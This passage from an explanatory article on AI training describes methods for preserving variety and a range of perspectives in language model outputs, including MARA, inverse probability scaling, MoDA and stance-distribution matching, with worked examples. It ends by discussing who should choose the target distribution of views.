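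The model then writes from the table, with an instruction to keep conditions and caveats. Lee and colleagues tested a similar instruction on company filings, asking for the comparisons, caveats and qualifiers needed to interpret each point. Ordinary summaries changed 31.5% of verdicts, while summaries written with the instruction changed 21.2% and were about the same length. On transcripts of earnings calls, where ordinary summaries already kept more of the context, the share of changed verdicts fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%.

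The resulting draft might read: "Nine of the ten comments supported the closure. Three mentioned safety, three mentioned trade and two mentioned noise. One shopkeeper supported it provided they can receive deliveries before 10. One resident opposed it because they drive their father to the dialysis clinic on Saturdays and 'Mill Street is the only way in'."

The last step is to mark each claim in the table as kept, weakened, reversed or missing. This draft keeps every claim except the one about cleaner air in comment 8. The organiser can now add it or decide it isn't worth the space.

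Researchers have tested parts of this check. Aghaebe and colleagues had a judge model list 8 to 20 opinions from the reviews and mark each as covered, distorted or missing, but they used the results to score summaries, not to repair them. Lee and colleagues had an agent compare summaries from two models, look up their disagreements in the source and choose the better-supported one. The share of changed verdicts on filings fell to 19.5%, compared with 21.2% for the instruction alone, so most of the improvement came from the instruction.

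Lee and colleagues had their agent choose between finished summaries rather than edit them, because in early trials its edits tended to damage context that the summaries had preserved. When the check finds a missing claim, adding one sentence from the table may therefore be safer than asking the model to revise the whole summary. If the model revises it, the organiser should repeat the check on every claim. No study here has tested these repairs.

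One person can read a table of ten comments, but with thousands, a model has to group similar claims. A rare reason can then disappear, for example if the model files comment 10 under "access and parking". Keeping claims with only one supporter in a separate list would reduce this risk, though that too is untested. Najera and colleagues suggest having several models interpret the comments and sending the ones they disagree on to a person. In their test on 40 comments, the human reader, after seeing the models' labels, often proposed a reading that none of the models had offered.

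## Training methods that preserve variety and perspectives

Prompts and decoding methods help only the people who use them, but a change in training can reach all of a model's users. Antislop trains a model to avoid listed phrases, which changes wording more than ideas. To change which ideas and views appear, a developer has to change the target distribution used in training. With the usual KL penalty, the target distribution favours answers that were already common or that earn slightly more reward. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace it with an even spread over good answers, the spread found in human data, or a mix of perspectives that the developer sets.

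### An even spread over good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that every good answer is equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold τ, and an answer counts as good if its reward is at least τ. One good answer z serves as the anchor, usually the one that the reference model finds most probable. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, while each good answer y gets the new reward

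r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

An answer y gets a larger bonus when the reference model gives it a lower probability. At the optimum, the probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β). With the new reward, this product equals π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which doesn't depend on y, so all good answers are equally likely.

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the reference model gave a common correct solution 30% of the time and a rare one 2%. Ordinary training would aim for about 94% and 6%. MARA leaves the common solution's reward at 1 and raises the rare one's to 1 + 0.1 · log(0.30/0.02), or about 1.27. The target then gives each solution about 50%, and wrong answers still get almost no probability.

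The method samples a batch of answers, scores them, picks the anchor from the good ones and passes the revised rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. GX-Chen and colleagues tested it on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and report more variety with no loss of quality. It worked with either direction of the KL penalty, but neither direction was enough without the method.

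MARA depends heavily on the threshold because it treats all answers above that threshold as equally good. In the simulation described earlier, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rare one had a reward of 1. With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.75, MARA would lower the better answer's reward to about 0.94 to make the two equally likely. Mistakes by the reward model could do more harm, because a garbled text that passes the threshold gets an especially large bonus when the reference model gives it such a low probability.

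A target that spreads probability evenly over texts can still spread it unevenly over ideas. If 99 good metaphors compare time to a river in different words and one compares it to a loom, the river gets 99% of the probability.

### Probability in proportion to reward

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose for collapse, divides each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. In their simplified model, the scaled reward r_i/p_i makes the average reward Σ r_j, and the rate at which an answer's score changes goes from p_i · (r_i − r̄) to

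r_i − p_i · Σ r_j.

This is positive when p_i is below r_i/Σ r_j and negative when p_i is above that value, so training settles where probability is proportional to reward. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.75 would get 57% and 43%. The gradient has to treat the p_i in the denominator as a fixed number. Otherwise the average scaled reward would be the same for every model, leaving nothing to improve.

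The researchers built this into GRPO, estimating an answer's probability from how often it occurs in the sampled group. Suppose that six of eight samples give the same correct answer, one gives a different correct answer and one gives a wrong answer.

| Answer | Times sampled | Reward | Relative to average | Scaled reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 6 | 1 | +0.13 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
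| Rare, correct | 1 | 1 | +0.13 | 8 | +6 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −2 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces the common answer six times and the rare one once. With scaling, training makes the common answer less frequent, even though it is correct, until both answers appear equally often.

Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO and FlowRL, another method that targets a distribution of outcomes, put most of their probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. Inverse probability scaling found all four regions, and its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the other two methods. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller (0.00037, compared with 0.00052).

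A target that makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward can favour mediocre answers when there are many of them. If two excellent answers each have a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones each have a reward of 0.1, the mediocre answers together get 83% of the probability. MARA's threshold would exclude them.

The method also works only when answers repeat, as grid positions and short answers do. Eight stories will nearly always be eight different texts, so each has a frequency of one eighth and scaling changes nothing. To use it for stories, a developer would first have to decide which ones count as the same.

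### Variety rewarded only above a quality threshold

Instead of relying on exact matching, a developer can reward answers for being semantically distant from one another. But if the reward doesn't depend on quality, a model can earn it most easily by not answering the question. If the other answers to "Name a shade of blue" are navy, teal and azure, a soup recipe is farther from them than cobalt is. Changing language or adding irrelevant detail can also increase the distance.

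Diversity-aware preference training selects for both diversity and quality. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), introduced in 2025, applies DPO to answers that are both unusual and above a quality threshold. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so an answer needs to score well on both. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), none of these earlier methods lets a user switch between one good answer and a varied set.

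The paper's own method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), adds that switch. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, for example "You are role 3". All six roles answer the same request, and each is rewarded for differing from the others. The numbers have no meaning at first, so the roles develop their specialities through this training. Without a role instruction, the model gives its ordinary single answer.

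The reward for each answer is

λ_q · quality + λ_d · gate · distance − penalties.

The two λs are weights, and the penalties cover excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold for each prompt, the software scores five answers from the model as it was before training and computes

lowest score + α · (highest score − average score).

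If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer that scores 2.5 gets no reward for being different, however unusual it is. The threshold is low enough that four of the five original answers would pass, so it screens out failures, and any further improvement in quality has to come from the separate quality reward.

Distance here means distance to the nearest of the other five answers. Suppose five roles answer "navy" and the sixth answers "teal", at a distance of 0.3. If the reward used average distance, each "navy" would still get 0.06 because of "teal". With nearest distance, each "navy" gets zero, so any of the five roles could increase its reward by giving a different answer.

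The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. Its average embedding distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best DivPO model, and its Vendi-type score was 4.4, compared with 2.86. Its average accuracy on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's with written reasoning switched off, and 7 points higher than DivPO's.

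The embedding results partly reflect the training objective, because the reward was itself an embedding distance. The count of shades is more direct evidence, though it covers only one simple request. MoDA also has no means of separating important differences from trivial ones. Six roles could produce six stylistically distinct defences of the same policy, none of which mentions the main objection to it. Because the ordinary mode is meant to stay unchanged, users benefit only if an application supplies the role instructions.

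### A distribution learned from human data

Adding variety to simulated survey responses helps only until they vary as much as real people's responses. Over-dispersion, the opposite of mode collapse, occurs when a model's answers vary more than those of the population it should represent. For example, if 90% of a group opposes a law but the simulated group splits evenly, the simulation overstates the group's disagreement.

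*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures both errors with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

C = Σ p_i².

The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the target population's C. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, a higher ratio means collapse, and a lower ratio means over-dispersion. The table shows three possible models of a population that splits 80 to 20.

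| Model's answers | C | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 2% | 0.96 | 1.41 | Collapsed |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 | Over-dispersed |
| 20% and 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | Right variety, wrong majority |

As the last row shows, a model can match the population's variety exactly while reversing its opinion. The ratio doesn't capture that reversal, so a developer also needs to compare the answers themselves.

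The remedy is ordinary SFT on answers drawn from the target population. The paper proves that the forward KL divergence, which SFT minimises, limits the gap between the two collision probabilities:

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target‖model).

If training brings the divergence down to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. With enough representative data and a model flexible enough to fit it, the gap should approach 0.

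The researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the four had median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. A ratio of 2.9 means the model had about a third as many effective choices as the real respondents. After training on enough data, all four came close to 1 on every survey. On human solutions to programming problems, measured by similarity of program structure, the models' ratios started at 0.74 to 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both above and below.

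This seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 results, where SFT removed most of the variety from the Think model. But that model was trained on answers from two teacher models, so it may have accurately reproduced a narrow range of answers. SFT can only reproduce the variety in its examples. A view held by 1% of people has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, and a model trained on a sample that under-represents a group learns to under-represent it too. Later preference training could also undo the result.

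### A mix of perspectives set by the developer

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues introduced alongside their experiments on one-sided training, lets the developer state how often each perspective should appear. It keeps the ordinary reward and KL penalty and subtracts a second penalty:

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − κ · KL(p‖q).

Here q is the target share of each perspective, p is the share of the model's answers that express it, and κ is the weight of the new penalty. If ordinary training would give perspective s a share of p₀(s), the optimum share is proportional to

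p₀(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w, with w = κ/(κ + β).

This is a compromise between the target shares and the shares that reward training would produce. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to express two views, answers that express one of them earn 0.3 more reward, and the developer wants that view to have a 60% share. The table gives the share of the higher-reward view.

| Weight of the new penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
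|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (ordinary training) | 95% | over 99.99% |
| κ = 0.1 | 85% | 96% |
| κ = 1 | 66% | 67% |

With κ = 1, the other view keeps about a third of the answers however small β becomes. With κ = 0.1, a weak KL penalty still lets reward override most of the target, so although no view disappears, one may keep too small a share to be useful.

The correction changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, responses keep the relative probabilities that reward training would give them. If reward training would make a clear argument for a view nine times as likely as a muddled one, the correction keeps that ratio. This protects quality, but each view may still collapse onto one standard argument.

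To apply the method, Dierking and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge. It first decided whether a question was relevant to the chosen value, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. For relevant questions, the model being trained wrote eight answers, and the judge placed each on a seven-point scale between the two sides. The software kept a running tally of roughly the last 256 ratings and added this amount to an answer's reward:

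κ · (log target share − log recent share).

With κ = 1, an answer at a point with a target of 25% and a recent share of 5% earns a bonus of about 1.6. If the target were 5% and the recent share 25%, it would lose about 1.6. Answers that the judge flagged as incoherent or off topic got less credit than any usable answer could, so the model couldn't use nonsense to fill a gap in the tally.

They tested the method twice on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In each run, a reward model pushed the answers toward one side of one value, while the stance target applied to a different value.

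| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded side | Competition and achievement | Indulgence |
| Default preference for that side, first checkpoint to last | 43% to 97% | 82% to 91% |
| Value with a stance target | Attitude to hierarchy | Individual or group |
| KL divergence from the target, before and after | 0.58 to 0.24 | 1.12 to 0.67 |

Both runs moved toward their targets while the reward still had its intended effect. The second run improved less, partly because many questions about the individual and the group also involved indulgence, so the two goals conflicted. Most of its gain came from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%.

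Dierking and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. They used the same judge to guide training and measure the outcome, so any bias in its ratings affects both. They report no matching runs with the reward but without the stance target, which would show how much variety the method preserved. They also do not establish whether the method preserves steerability. A developer could combine it with recognition-only fine-tuning, which restored steerability in their other experiments.

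The theory sets a target for each prompt, but the experiments pooled all relevant questions because estimating each perspective's share for a single prompt takes many samples. A model can meet a pooled target by always taking the individual's side on work questions and the group's side on family questions. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled target may be more natural, since what matters in use is how often each perspective appears overall. With such a model, however, someone who asks only about work would still see only the individual's side.

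### Changing the penalty instead of the reward

Other methods keep the same reward but change how training penalises departures from the reference model. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace reverse KL with forward KL or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the symmetric measure used earlier to compare word counts.

Their procedure also applies the divergence penalty to only some problems. Before training, the model tries each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves form a rehearsal set, and the rest form an exploration set. Training on the exploration set uses only the reward. On the rehearsal set, the penalty keeps the model close to correct answers it gave before training. With forward KL, this amounts to SFT on those answers.

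The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in one try and in at least one of 16 tries. Bird matches the training data, and Spider uses other databases. The last column shows the average for six mathematics tests with several tries each. The training did not cover mathematics.

| Training | Bird, 1 try | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Mathematics |
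|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

All the methods raised accuracy on the first try, but each solved fewer query problems in 16 tries than the untrained model. On Bird, the new penalties roughly halved that loss compared with GRPO, though reverse KL did about as well. The new penalties' clearest advantage was on other databases and mathematics, where they kept abilities that the other methods damaged.

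Rehearsal probably explains part of this advantage, but a comparison within the study suggests that the direction of the divergence matters too. Li and colleagues tested a family of divergences between reverse and forward KL. As they moved toward forward KL, the share of Spider problems solved in 16 tries rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

Too much rehearsal lowers first-try accuracy. When the researchers used every problem for both rehearsal and exploration, the model solved 76.6% of Bird problems within 16 tries, more than before training. But it solved only 57.4% on the first try, less than with GRPO. They recommend rehearsing only the problems that the model solved in all eight attempts. With this approach and the Jensen–Shannon penalty, the model solved 61.4% on the first try and 73.5% within 16.

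Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, doubt that any fixed penalty reliably preserves variety. They prove that, with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy if the reward gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty weight β. In their experiments, GRPO with each of these penalties eventually suffered a sudden drop in accuracy, which they attribute to the loss of alternative strategies. Their remedy gives the model different solution methods to try during training and stops any one from dominating the updates.

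The gains in the table are compatible with the theorem, because the theorem concerns large reward gaps and the gains come from particular settings and training lengths. *SAGE* (2026) adds that weakening or replacing the KL penalty can widen a model's coverage but often makes training unstable or lowers accuracy on the first try.

Whether to change the penalty or the reward depends on the reference model. If it already gives a good range of answers and training is destroying them, rehearsal with a different divergence can help keep them. If it gives one good answer 15 times as often as another, neither direction of KL penalty will even them out when their rewards are equal. MARA and inverse probability scaling can, but they rely on the reward to identify good answers. Li and colleagues describe their penalty as compatible with methods that reshape the reward, so a developer could use both.

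### Who should set the target

All these methods require someone to decide what the right distribution is. An even spread over good answers is an easy choice for metaphors and jokes, but the choice is much harder for political opinions and advice. Dierking and colleagues distinguish the normative question of which principles should guide a model from the technical question of how to make it follow them, and address the technical one.

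In an invented example, people ask a model whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Some residents would go further and ban cars there.

| Target | Oppose the charge | Support it | Ban cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' views | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Equal space | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Transport economists' views | 15% | 80% | 5% |

Matching a model's answers to public opinion has democratic appeal, and outsiders can check the answers against survey figures. It is also the obvious choice for simulating a population. But the developer has to decide which public to match, since the city's residents, the country's voters and the model's users may disagree. Popular beliefs can also be false. And a small minority's view will still rarely appear, so someone who asks three times has only a 14% chance of seeing the case for a ban.

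Equal space raises that chance to 70%, which suits a person who wants to know the arguments before taking a side. Someone must decide which views are reasonable enough to include and how finely to divide them. If supporters of the charge are split into those who would exempt disabled drivers and those who would not, there are four equal shares, and half of the answers support the charge instead of a third. Readers may also mistake a rare position for a common one if the model presents it as often as the others.

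Expert opinion is the strongest guide to matters of fact, such as whether the charge would reduce traffic. It has less authority on whether making poorer drivers pay is fair, because that depends on values as well as evidence. The choice of experts can also determine the result, because transport economists, doctors and disability advocates might all give different shares.

A sensible policy could therefore use expert judgment for the factual parts of a question and a wider range of views for the rest. It would also have to specify whether views should vary between answers or within each one. Neutral answers had a share of 0 in both of Dierking and colleagues' targets, so the targets favoured a model that takes different sides on different occasions. This works for a simulated population, but a person who asks for advice may be better served by one answer that sets out the main positions,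 because otherwise they would hear one side at random.

Ordinary preference training already has a target, so developers don't stay neutral by leaving it unchanged. It can turn a narrow majority among paid raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers, a result few people would choose deliberately. Developers are in the best position to set and test a different target, but letting them choose it gives private companies influence over which opinions millions of people encounter. A public body would have a stronger claim to speak for citizens, though a government could use the same power to favour its own views. If the model remains steerable, users can choose for themselves, but many will never change the default.

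Letting the organiser decide is easiest to justify in a narrow setting, such as a consultation with published rules. Developers of general assistants can reasonably be expected to publish at least the target, the views it covers and the shares they measure. Outsiders could then criticise the choice of target separately from the model's failure to meet it.
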